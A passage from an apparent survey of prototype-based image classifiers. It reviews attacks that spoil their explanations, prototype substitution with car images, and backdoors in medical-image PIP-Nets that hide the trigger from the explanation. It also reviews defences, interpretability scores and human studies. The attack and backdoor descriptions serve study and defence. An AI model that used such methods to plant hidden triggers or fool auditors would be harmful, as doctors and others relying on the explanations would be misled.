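Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the decodable network by Li and colleagues. Their attacker knows the whole network but changes only the image, trying to keep the label and spoil the explanation. The attack starts from a handwritten digit x with the correct label y and searches for pixel changes that increase

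D(x, y) − λ × R(x, y)

D is the root mean square of the distances from the image to the prototypes of its own digit, R is the same measure for the prototypes of all other digits, and λ sets the balance between them. Another term penalizes changes to the predicted label.

In one example, an unaltered image of a 2 was 0.23 and 0.34 from the two prototypes that look like a 2, and at least 1.10 from all the others. After the attack, those two distances rose to 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94. The network still labelled the image a 2 because its last layer adds up all 15 weighted distances rather than using only the nearest prototype.

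A user who saw only the nearest prototype would see a 0 given as the reason for the answer "2". Seeing all 15 distances might alert the user to a problem, since they now ranged from 0.94 to 1.63 and no prototype was a close match. In four of the paper's five examples, the nearest prototype became a wrong digit. In the other, an altered 7 stayed closest to a 7. Across the test set, the altered images were on the whole no closer to the correct digit's prototypes than to those of the nearest wrong digit.

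Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost ten times the limit in the experiment that moved a head prototype to a bird's stomach. A digit remains readable after such a change, but a photograph would look noisy.

Zheng and colleagues trace the weakness to the encoder. An earlier definition of self-explaining models required the weights in an explanation to stay stable when the input changes slightly. The network by Li and colleagues meets this condition automatically, because its weights are the same for every image. But the condition does not limit how far a small change to the image can move its latent vector, and the attack exploits that.

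An attacker who cannot see inside a network can still change the label it gives an image. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, including two ProtoPNets with 20 prototypes per class. The attacker could submit images and see the classifier's outputs, and in some attacks also trained a substitute network to imitate the target.

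One hypothesis was that prototype networks would be harder to attack because the attacker would have to manipulate the explanation too. Acharya and colleagues conclude that, judged by accuracy alone, the ProtoPNets were as vulnerable as the other models, though results varied by attack. Under an attack that changed a single pixel, a ProtoPNet with a VGG-16 backbone classified 54.6% of 500 ballot images correctly, while an ordinary VGG-16 classified all of them correctly. Under another attack, a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-20 backbone was correct on 33.4%, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary ResNet-20. Printing and scanning the altered ballots removed most of the effect, and both ProtoPNets then classified at least 99% correctly under seven of eight attacks.

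Like the earlier attacks on text classifiers, these targeted only the labels, so they do not show whether the explanations would have exposed the attack. A person who saw a blank bubble matched with a filled one would probably be suspicious.

### A zero that counts against zero

A decoded prototype can mislead users even when nobody has tampered with it. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, trained a network with several layers of prototypes to distinguish zeros from all other digits. They then copied its four deepest prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, which reached 99.83% accuracy. One of the four decoded to a clear 0, and the 12 test images closest to it were all zeros. Yet its weights tied it mainly to the class of other digits (66% after a softmax).

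The network still labelled those 12 zeros correctly. It multiplies distances by weights, so a prototype at a distance close to zero adds almost nothing to either class, and the other three prototypes determine the label. Li and colleagues' prototype that looked like a 2 but was more strongly connected to 7 and 8 could mislead users in the same way. Showing the weights would reveal the mismatch, but while this network has only eight, a ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 400,000.

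García-Cuesta and colleagues warn in their abstract that people can manipulate prototypes "deliberately or inadvertently", but their experiments demonstrate only inadvertent manipulation. One experiment suggests that a sharp prototype image proves little. The researchers used random vectors as the prototypes of a network for all ten digits and kept them fixed during training. The network was about as accurate as one with prototypes copied from a trained model, and the random vectors decoded to sharp digits because training had arranged the digits around them.

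### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker with full access to a trained network, who replaces its stored prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, the vision transformer whose prototypes consist of several patches, to identify birds. For each of its 2,000 prototypes, they searched 8,144 photographs of cars for the most similar patches and stored the vectors of those patches instead. They then refitted the network. In a second version, they used 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 species that are not in CUB. The table gives average accuracy on CUB over five runs:

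| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from unfamiliar birds | Prototypes from cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With CaiT, using the cars lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, and they worked as well as the unfamiliar birds. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest of the three models, lost 6.7 points. The better baseline for CaiT's 85.7% is the 87.2% that Baniecki and Biecek got from their own training, but they compare it with the 85.8% that Ma and colleagues had published, which makes the loss look negligible.

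Pictures of cars can identify birds because the last layer only needs scores that differ between species. If a blue car door scores 3.0 against a lazuli bunting and 1.5 against a sparrow, it separates them as well as a real blue wing that scores 3.8 and 2.3. The manipulated network matched blue parts of birds with blue parts of cars. It also matched a least auklet's eye with a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

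The size of the search also helps, because many bird prototypes will have a fairly close substitute among the roughly 1.6 million tokens in the car photographs. When Baniecki and Biecek instead projected the prototypes during training and limited each species to about 41 randomly assigned car photographs, accuracy was between 68.6% and 77.1%.

### Whether the networks are uninterpretable

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their experiment firmly supports a narrower claim, that good accuracy does not guarantee meaningful prototypes, since a ProtoViT with cars as prototypes identified 86% of the birds.

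The broader conclusion does not follow from the substitution. The manipulated network did compare birds with cars, so its explanations were still true in that sense. A user who saw the full source photographs would see cars and know that something was wrong. An ordinary classifier has no such display, so its users could not notice tampering this way.

Baniecki and Biecek point out that this safeguard is weaker if users see only small patches. An orange patch of car paint could pass for plumage. The unfamiliar birds would be even harder to notice, because a user would have to realise that a prototype for one species shows a magpie, which is not among the 200 species.

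They also argue that people tend to see a resemblance between any two images, and they warn that their own interpretations of some matches, such as a black wing with a black car door, are only biased approximations of what the network learned. This concern is fair, but it applies equally to a network with its original prototypes. The cars are even more informative in one respect. If a blue bird matches a blue car, colour is an obvious candidate for the reason, whereas two blue birds have many other features in common.

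A useful control would be a ProtoViT with random vectors as prototypes. If it were nearly as accurate after refitting, the car experiment would mainly show how well the last layer can classify using arbitrary reference points. If it were much less accurate, the car patches must have preserved something useful from the original prototypes. Either way, the architecture alone cannot guarantee interpretability, so someone has to examine each trained network's prototypes.

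### Backdoors that the explanation hides

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by influencing its training. The network behaves normally until an image contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner, and then gives the wrong label. Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal.

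In a disguising attack, the explanation stays close to the one for the same image without the trigger. In a red herring attack, the explanation changes to give convincing but false evidence for the new label. The explanations for both classes have to hide the trigger, because a doctor who asks why the network did not choose "malignant" might otherwise find it in the explanation for that class.

The trigger changed the label about 85% of the time on average across both attacks, three backbones and the two kinds of image, with results ranging from 74.6% to 97.3%. The paper reports accuracy losses of up to 5 points on ordinary images, though its tables include drops of 5.3 and 6.4 points. Checking accuracy would often miss the backdoor. With ConvNeXt-Tiny as the backbone, for example, the red herring attack changed more than 95% of labels and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

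Inspecting the prototypes in advance would not help much either. If none of the images that illustrate the prototypes contains the trigger, inspection cannot reveal the backdoor. One of the manipulated networks had only 70 prototypes, so a person could check them all and still find nothing wrong.

The evidence that explanations hide the trigger is weaker than the evidence that labels change. The success rate is based only on labels. Baniecki and Biecek measured how far the explanations moved from the original network's. Adding the trigger increased this difference by a factor of 1.3 in the disguising attack and 26 in the red herring attack. They illustrate the effect with selected examples, including failures in which the heatmap highlighted the trigger. They don't report how often the explanations hid the trigger, or whether doctors would be fooled.

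A disguise cannot keep every prototype score unchanged when the trigger changes the label, because PIP-Net computes its class totals from those scores alone. In one disguising example, a single additional prototype accounts for the changed label, and that prototype looks plausible.

That prototype can appear far from the trigger if the backbone's receptive field is large. A small receptive field, like PixPNet's, should make the disguise harder, because any new match would have to lie near the trigger in the corner.

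### Defences

Anyone who has the original training images can easily detect substitution by repeating the projection, which should leave every prototype unchanged, apart from rounding error. Prototypes taken from cars would fail this test. The test would not help if the attacker had also supplied the training images. Showing the whole source photograph next to each patch requires less work, but someone still has to look at the photographs.

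Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that this kind of substitution does not work on PIP-Net, because it has no projection step. But PIP-Net's pictures come from a separate search through a set of images. Someone who controlled that set could change the pictures without changing the network or its accuracy, so an auditor also has to check where the images came from.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models for secure applications. These models learn named attributes such as "red throat" from labelled examples and use them to predict the class. An attacker cannot replace a named attribute with part of a car without being noticed. Baniecki and Biecek also expect backdoors to be easier to find in these models, but they leave testing this to future work.

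Robust training is a way to address altered inputs. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* presents the noise and compression experiments as a warning about these networks rather than a reason to reject them, and cites a method for certifying the robustness of nearest-prototype classifiers. For example, suppose an input is at a distance of 1 from the nearest prototype of the correct class and 3 from the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the input by one unit can increase the first distance by at most 1 and reduce the second by at most 1, so the label cannot change unless the input moves by at least 1.

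This guarantee applies in the latent space, where the network compares inputs with prototypes. With a deep backbone, a tiny change to the pixels may move the latent vector a long way. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) therefore train the backbone to limit this movement. If the latent vector moves at most L times as far as the input, and the label stays the same for latent movements up to ε, then the label also stays the same for input changes up to ε / L, which is 0.2 when ε = 1 and L = 5.

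The same limit would also restrict the attack by Zheng and colleagues, who had proposed a condition of this kind for the encoder. The image's distance from any prototype could change by at most L times the change to the image, so a digit that started very close to the right prototype could not move far from it.

On handwritten digits, the network by Khan and colleagues kept about 52.9% accuracy under a strong attack that changed pixels by up to 0.20, while the versions without the constraint almost completely failed. But training only encourages the network to meet the constraint, by testing random changes around the training images, so it does not guarantee robustness. Khan and colleagues also cite a re-examination of 49 defences against such attacks, in which stronger attacks revealed lower robustness than originally reported in all but one case. Their prototypes represent whole images,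 so the method would need further testing on prototypes of bird parts. It also requires an honest developer, because a supplier who plants a backdoor controls the training and can leave the constraint out.

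## Measuring the quality of prototype explanations

Checking every prototype in a trained network by hand is slow, because there may be 2,000 of them. Accuracy can't replace this check, as the ProtoViT with car prototypes showed, and printed examples are not much better. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) shows two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One matches the head in almost every photograph, while the other moves between the wing, belly and feet. If a paper printed only the first, readers would not know that the network also had an inconsistent prototype.

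### Counting body parts

Purity, consistency and stability all rely on the 15 body parts that workers marked in CUB. To measure purity, researchers take the ten images that a prototype matches most strongly and cut out a square 32 pixels wide around each match:

purity = highest value, over all parts, of (squares that contain the part / 10)

A prototype's purity is the share of its image squares that contain its most common part. If the beak lies in eight of ten squares, the forehead in six and a wing in one, the purity is 0.8. PIP-Net's prototypes reached a purity of up to 0.93 on CUB. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024), which arranges prototypes along an evolutionary tree, gives some evidence that low purity indicates a bad prototype. The prototypes its network masked out had an average purity of 0.29, compared with 0.77 for the rest.

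The ten strongest matches show a prototype at its best. Huang and colleagues' consistency score uses every test photograph of the prototype's species instead, with a box 72 pixels wide around each match:

a(p, i) = share of these photographs in which prototype p's box contains part i

consistency score = share of prototypes for which some part has a(p, i) ≥ 0.8

Their stability score repeats the matching after adding random noise to the photographs:

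stability score = share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts as before, averaged over all prototypes

Suppose a network has two prototypes and ten test photographs:

| | First prototype | Second prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part found most often | Eye, in 9 photographs | Wing, in 5 photographs |
| Consistent | Yes | No |
| Same parts after noise | In 7 photographs | In 4 photographs |

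The consistency score is 50%, and the stability score is the average of 70% and 40%, or 55%.

Both the consistency and stability scores can miss flaws in a prototype. A box 72 pixels wide covers about a tenth of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so it can contain the beak, eye and throat together, and a prototype whose location varies around the head may still count as consistent. A prototype that always lands on open water has no parts in its box before or after the noise is added, so the stability formula counts it as perfectly stable. The consistency score would detect this flaw, which is a reason to report both scores.

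Huang and colleagues also place the box at the peak of the enlarged activation map. If that map highlights the wrong place, the scores will be wrong too. This is most likely for ProtoTree, because enlarged maps often wrongly place its prototypes on the background.

### Scores of the main designs

Huang and colleagues measured five existing designs and their own on CUB. These are averages over the same five backbones. Deformable ProtoPNet is the design with movable pieces, and the last three rows add the parts of their redesign one at a time:

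| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoTree | 16.9% | 23.6% | 71.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 24.2% | 57.6% | 79.1% |
| ProtoPool | 38.7% | 59.0% | 80.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.6% | 60.1% | 81.4% |
| TesNet | 54.8% | 63.4% | 83.3% |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 51.5% | 61.9% | 83.0% |
| With score aggregation | 62.5% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| With feature alignment too | 65.9% | 69.2% | 84.7% |

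About three quarters of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of them are not interpretable. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a prototype for yellow feathers could match the belly in one photograph and the throat in another and still make sense to a person.

Huang and colleagues add two modules to a revised ProtoPNet. One of them, score aggregation, lets a prototype add points only to its own species. In the original design, a prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow. They also found that refitting the last layer could give a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that a good match lowered that species' score. Score aggregation instead gives each species' prototypes positive weights that add up to 1.

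Feature alignment tries to keep each latent patch tied to its place in the image. It compares every pair of grid positions in an early layer, where location is still well preserved, and in the last layer:

penalty = average of max(|late similarity − early similarity| − 0.1, 0)

If two positions have a cosine similarity of 0.2 in the early layer and 0.9 in the last, the pair contributes 0.6.

The full redesign beats TesNet by 11 points on consistency, 6 on stability and 1.4 on accuracy. But about two thirds of its gain in consistency over the original ProtoPNet came before either module was added, from a different similarity function, a penalty that keeps a species' prototypes apart, and new training settings. Careful changes to the old design also improved accuracy a good deal by themselves.

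Huang and colleagues argue that accuracy and interpretability rise together, and the first five rows of the table rank in the same order in every column. The pattern does not always hold, though. With a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, ProtoTree's accuracy rose to 82.2%, but its consistency was only 16.4%. Among the ProtoPNets, the one with VGG-19 had the highest consistency (31.6%) but tied for the lowest accuracy (78.0%).

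The two scores can also rank models differently. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the PixPNet with a VGG-16 backbone had higher consistency than the one with VGG-19 (69.5% versus 47.6%) but lower stability (51.6% versus 64.2%). Which model has the better prototypes depends on whether the user cares more about consistency across different photographs or stability under noise.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

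A single number cannot cover everything that people want from an explanation. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert apply a list of twelve properties to these networks:

| Property | What it asks |
| --- | --- |
| Correctness | Does the explanation match what the network computed? |
| Completeness | How much of the network's behaviour does it cover? |
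| Consistency | Do identical inputs get the same explanation, even after retraining? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the network chose this class and not another? |
| Covariate complexity | Can people understand each prototype? |
| Compactness | How much do they have to read? |
| Composition | Is the format clear? |
| Confidence | Does it include reliable probabilities? |
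| Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know? |
| Controllability | Can users change it, and the model with it? |

The names can be confusing because "consistency" here concerns repeated runs, while Huang and colleagues' consistency score falls under covariate complexity and their stability score falls under continuity.

Nauta and Seifert warn against judging prototypes by one property alone. If a classifier only has to detect "sun or dog", one prototype that responds to both would be as compact as possible, but two separate prototypes would be easier to understand. They also suggest tests that need no part annotations, such as intruder detection, in which people try to find the one patch in a set that does not match a prototype. In an earlier study of this kind, which used image segments instead of part-prototypes, 97% to 99%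 of answers were correct, so Nauta and Seifert recommend harder intruders that match the prototype slightly.

### QuanProto and its conflicting results

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller's software library QuanProto, described in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, has 22 metrics, 13 of them new, for five properties of explanations: completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness. Some build on the misalignment measures by Sacha and colleagues. One metric can measure more than one property. For instance, the distance between two peaks on the activation grid should be small when they belong to the same prototype before and after noise is added (continuity), and large when they belong to different prototypes (contrastivity).

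They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. In the results for birds, a prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the image:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Active prototypes per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
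| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPool has the smallest model, but PIP-Net has the fewest active prototypes except on NICO, a set of animal photographs, where PIP-Net had 71 and ProtoPool had 3. PIP-Net had close to 70 on all four datasets, whether they had 200 species or ten animals. Its count may depend more on the size of the grid, since each of the 49 patches has to be assigned to a prototype, than on how many prototypes the task needs.

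PIP-Net also did best at keeping its prototypes distinct and its matches steady under mild changes to brightness, blur and compression. Schlinge and colleagues call it the most interpretable of the three. ProtoPNet did poorly on most other measures, but its prototypes overlapped least with the background. The researchers suggest that prototypes shared between classes tend to match backgrounds because many classes have similar backgrounds. Pruning hardly changed ProtoPNet's results, so it does not seem to have removed background prototypes as intended.

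All three networks had low part consistency, but their scores can't be compared with Huang and colleagues' because QuanProto averages the parts' shares instead of taking the highest. If the average covers all 15 parts, a prototype that shows only the beak every time scores 7%, while one whose box always contains five parts scores 33%, so vaguer prototypes would score higher. The networks were also less accurate than in their original papers, and PIP-Net normally uses a 28 by 28 grid, so the ranking might change under better conditions.

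### How many prototypes guarantee the prediction

Nauta and Seifert consider part-prototype networks complete by design, because the explanation is the computation. This holds for the full list of scores, but users normally see about ten of them. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how many scores users would have to see for the explanation to guarantee the prediction.

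Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. A display of only the strongest match would attribute the decision to the royal beak. But another image could have the same royal beak score, along with scores of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. Its strongest match would still be the royal beak, but the network would classify it as an emperor, by 137 to 115.

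An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent patches and prototypes that rules this out. Every image for which those facts hold must get the same label. To check a set, the program takes the worst case for the predicted class c against each rival class k:

Σⱼ min [(w(c, j) − w(k, j)) × aⱼ] ≥ 0

Here aⱼ is the score of prototype j, w is its weight for a class, and the minimum is taken over all scores consistent with the known facts. If the user sees the strongest matches in order, any hidden score must lie between 0 and the lowest score shown. If only the royal beak is shown, the hidden scores could be as high as 8, and the worst case is 216 for emperor and 120 for royal. Adding the neck patch limits the hidden scores to 3, and the worst case becomes 81 for emperor and 95 for royal. Two prototypes are therefore enough, but a display of only supporting evidence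 would omit the second, because it is evidence for emperor.

Real networks need many more prototypes. A ProtoPNet for birds needed 239 on average, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for incorrect ones. For cars, the average was 25 overall and 12 for correct predictions, which is close to the number usually displayed. Of the seven datasets, only handwritten digits had an average below ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original explanations from these networks are misleading.

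Their second method gives the distances between particular patches and particular prototypes. If a patch is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. The program adds such facts until they guarantee the label, then removes any that the guarantee doesn't need. The resulting set is minimal in that no remaining fact can be removed, though a different set might be smaller. For birds that the network misidentified, the guarantee required all 98,000 pairs of patches and prototypes.

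These sizes are probably larger than a user needs, because the worst case may be a combination of scores that no real photograph would produce. Soria and colleagues suggest that large explanations could indicate uncertain predictions. They could, but the gap between the two highest class totals might do so about as well with far less computation.

*Beyond L₂*, a 2026 extension by Soria and colleagues, adapted their method to other similarity functions. On birds, a newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, a version with Gaussian prototypes 95, ProtoPool 67, TesNet 58 and PIP-Net 18. PIP-Net benefits from its sparse, non-negative weights, but the number it needed varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38.

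They prefer to compare networks by relative size, the share of all possible facts that the explanation uses. ProtoPool does badly by this measure because its explanation uses 67 prototypes, about 30% of the total. However, a person has to read 67 prototypes no matter how many the network has, and a designer could lower the relative size by adding prototypes that do nothing.

### Missing annotations and evidence from people

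Few datasets have the annotations that the part-based scores require. Schlinge and colleagues could measure part consistency and background overlap only on CUB, because their other three datasets have no part labels or object masks. A hospital that wanted to measure the purity of its X-ray prototypes would first have to pay experts to mark the anatomy. Even with labels, the scores measure where a prototype lands, not what it responds to, so a prototype that responds to the color red and one that responds to webbing could both score perfectly by landing on the same foot.

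Designers can also train a model to score highly. Ten identical head prototypes would all pass the consistency test, though nine would be redundant, and detecting this would require a measure of variety like the one used for DAPL. Huang and colleagues proposed their scores in the same paper as the redesign that raises them. They did not train on the part labels, so the gain is less likely to be artificial, but a test not used in the design would be more convincing.

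There is also little evidence that the scores predict whether people can use the explanations. *The Co-12 Recipe* reports that automated scores based on annotations have correlated poorly with people's behaviour in user studies. One study found almost no relation between how well heatmaps located objects and how confident participants were when predicting a model's output. That finding concerns heatmaps, so it may not apply to purity or consistency.

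Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, instead had online workers judge the prototypes, using three measures designed for the purpose. Huang and colleagues avoided this approach because it takes more labour and gives subjective results. Running both kinds of test on the same networks would show whether raising consistency from 55% to 66% makes any difference to users.

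## Do prototype explanations help people judge decisions?

Davoodi and colleagues hired online workers to judge whether prototypes made sense to them. But someone can find a prototype clear without being able to predict the network's output from it or notice when that output is wrong. A doctor mostly needs to notice wrong outputs. Someone could predict every label from the explanations and still accept every mistake, because the explanation of a mistake also supports the label the network chose.

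### Two tasks with hidden labels

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They also tested heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary classifier's prediction. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heatmap is built in. Each of the 19 studies had 50 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

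In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, each with one prediction and its explanation, and rated their confidence that each prediction was right. Half of the predictions were wrong. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct.

Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that a participant who recognised a cardinal could not reject the label "blue jay" without looking at the explanation. But without the names, a control group that saw no explanations would have had no basis for answering. They could therefore compare their results only with guessing, which would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

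These are the results for birds:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right class chosen from four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

The last row covers only photographs that the classifier had identified correctly.

### Trust in wrong predictions

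Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation, whether or not the prediction is right. They conclude that explanations create trust, but testing this requires a comparison group that sees no explanations. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of retrieved neighbours, people who saw only a label and a confidence accepted 59% of the wrong bird labels, so people may be about as trusting without an explanation.

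Despite the reported bias, ProtoPNet's explanations contained some information about errors. Its users accepted correct predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 18.0 points for BagNet, 5.2 for Grad-CAM and 3.2 for ProtoTree.

That information may have come from seeing photographs of the predicted species. ProtoPNet displays the training images behind its prototypes, while the heatmaps show only the input. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues repeated the heatmap studies with three example photographs from the predicted class, and the difference in acceptance rose to 20.0 points for Grad-CAM and 28.0 for BagNet. A heatmap with three ordinary photographs was therefore at least as useful as ProtoPNet's ten matches.

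As with retrieved neighbours, people would do better in normal conditions by accepting every prediction. The ProtoPNet in the study was correct about 79.9% of the time, while people who judged its predictions at the rates in the table would be correct about 68% of the time. Real users would also see the species names and could draw on their own knowledge.

### Why Grad-CAM did better in the second task

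Grad-CAM's lead over ProtoPNet in the distinction task, 71.2% to 54.5%, depends partly on how Kim and colleagues displayed the explanations. They adjusted the brightness of the four Grad-CAM heatmaps together, so a class with stronger evidence could have a visibly brighter map. For ProtoPNet, they shuffled the prototypes and removed the similarity scores, weights, class totals and activation maps. They wanted people to judge similarity for themselves, and anyone who saw the totals could have picked the highest. Brightness cannot fully explain Grad-CAM's lead, because the BagNet maps also kept their relative brightness and BagNet users did worse than ProtoPNet users.

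Each participant in the ProtoPNet version judged only four photographs, because the explanations took so long to read. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies lasted 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the heatmap studies. The network had classified all four photographs correctly, so the 54.5% measures how often people could identify the network's first choice, not how well they could catch its mistakes. Kim and colleagues did include misclassified photographs in the heatmap studies. On those photographs, people chose the right bird only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

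ProtoTree needed the most simplification because its tree had 511 nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Participants therefore saw the network's decisions up to the last two nodes and made those two themselves, by judging whether each prototype was present. They were correct 33.8% of the time, which is not far above guessing. They understood decision trees, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple tree for classifying fruit, so the difficulty seems to lie in deciding whether a patch of one bird matches a patch of another.

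### Similarity ratings

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching region, on a scale from 1 to 4. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's similarity scores (0.06). This supports the objection by Hoffmann and colleagues that the network's measure of similarity differs from people's.

The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task, and conclude that there is a gap between the network and people. Those p-values are consistent with a correlation over ten points, presumably a species' ten prototypes ranked from most to least similar. If so, a negative correlation means that people gave higher ratings to the matches the network ranked first. With ten points, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 in magnitude to be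 significant, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

People used the prototypes as the designers intended, choosing the bird whose parts looked most alike. On average, they rated the similarity of ProtoPNet's matches at 2.9 for classes they judged correct and 2.0 or 2.1 for classes they judged incorrect. However, the network's similarity scores did not always agree with their own judgments of similarity.

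### The accuracy people would give up

At the end of each study, participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. Averaged over all 19 studies, they wanted 6.2 points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a high-risk use, a self-driving car. ProtoPNet's users wanted 4.1 or 5.8 points more for the low-risk use, depending on the task, and 9.4 or 9.7 for the high-risk use. ProtoPNeXt was less than four points behind the unconstrained classifiers of 2020, so people with these preferences would choose the prototype model.

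It is unclear whether they would be wise to do so, since the explanations they wanted had helped them only a little. Their answers also varied widely, with a spread almost as large as the averages. One participant would have switched for a one-point margin, while others wanted a large one because they could not question a model that gave no reasons. People also overestimated their understanding. In the ProtoPNet distinction study, they rated it at 4.1 out of 5 after the introduction and 3.7 after learning how they had done.

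### Prototypes, matches and decisions judged separately

Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* tested only two part-prototype networks, on one dataset, and relied on rating scales that people interpret differently. They also say that ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover more than the region that matched, and that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents how these networks decide. The last objection matters most because it affects what the 54.5% means. The objection to rating scales matters less because the main agreement results count only whether people accepted a prediction.

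Their own experiments cover six part-prototype networks and ACE, a method that finds recurring image segments but does not classify images. One of the networks, SPARROW, is a variant of ProtoPNet trained to make its prototypes narrower and more distinct. The images showed birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals from ImageNet. They outlined the part of the heatmap above 70% instead of drawing rectangles. Workers had to pass a qualification test without a mistake.

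In the first experiment, workers compared the prototypes of two methods and chose the more understandable one. In the second, they compared two matches, each consisting of a prototype and the region it matched in a new image, and chose the match with the greater resemblance. Davoodi and colleagues then repeated both experiments with the options "both" and "none", because even the better of two prototypes may be poor. In the third, workers saw an image's ten strongest matches and guessed which class the network had predicted. The table gives the share of prototypes and matches that workers selected when they could also answer "both" or "none", and the share of decisions that they predicted:

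| Method | Prototypes selected | Matches selected | Decisions predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

TesNet also did best in the direct comparisons, where workers chose 73.3% of its prototypes and 71.9% of its matches. ProtoTree was second for prototypes, at 63.6%, and ProtoPNet was second for matches, at 64.5%. Most of the later designs therefore had less convincing matches than ProtoPNet, the network they were meant to improve.

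All these figures pool the three datasets, so the ranking might differ between birds and cars. For instance, ProtoPool was only 49.5% accurate on cars, which may have lowered its results.

The low figures in the middle column are the most damaging for these networks. Workers found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes acceptable but fewer than half of its matches. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier only needs the right prototype to be closer than the wrong ones, even if it is not very close. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the ImageNet animals with one prototype for each of the seven classes, although the matches looked very different from each other.

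Across the five designs that both teams tested, the rank correlation between the workers' ranking and Huang and colleagues' automated consistency score is exactly zero. TesNet came first in both rankings, but the workers ranked ProtoTree's prototypes second, while the consistency score put ProtoTree last. The two teams trained their own networks and used different images, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, it gives no reason to think that prototypes with higher consistency scores are clearer to people.

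### Predicting a label from the numbers

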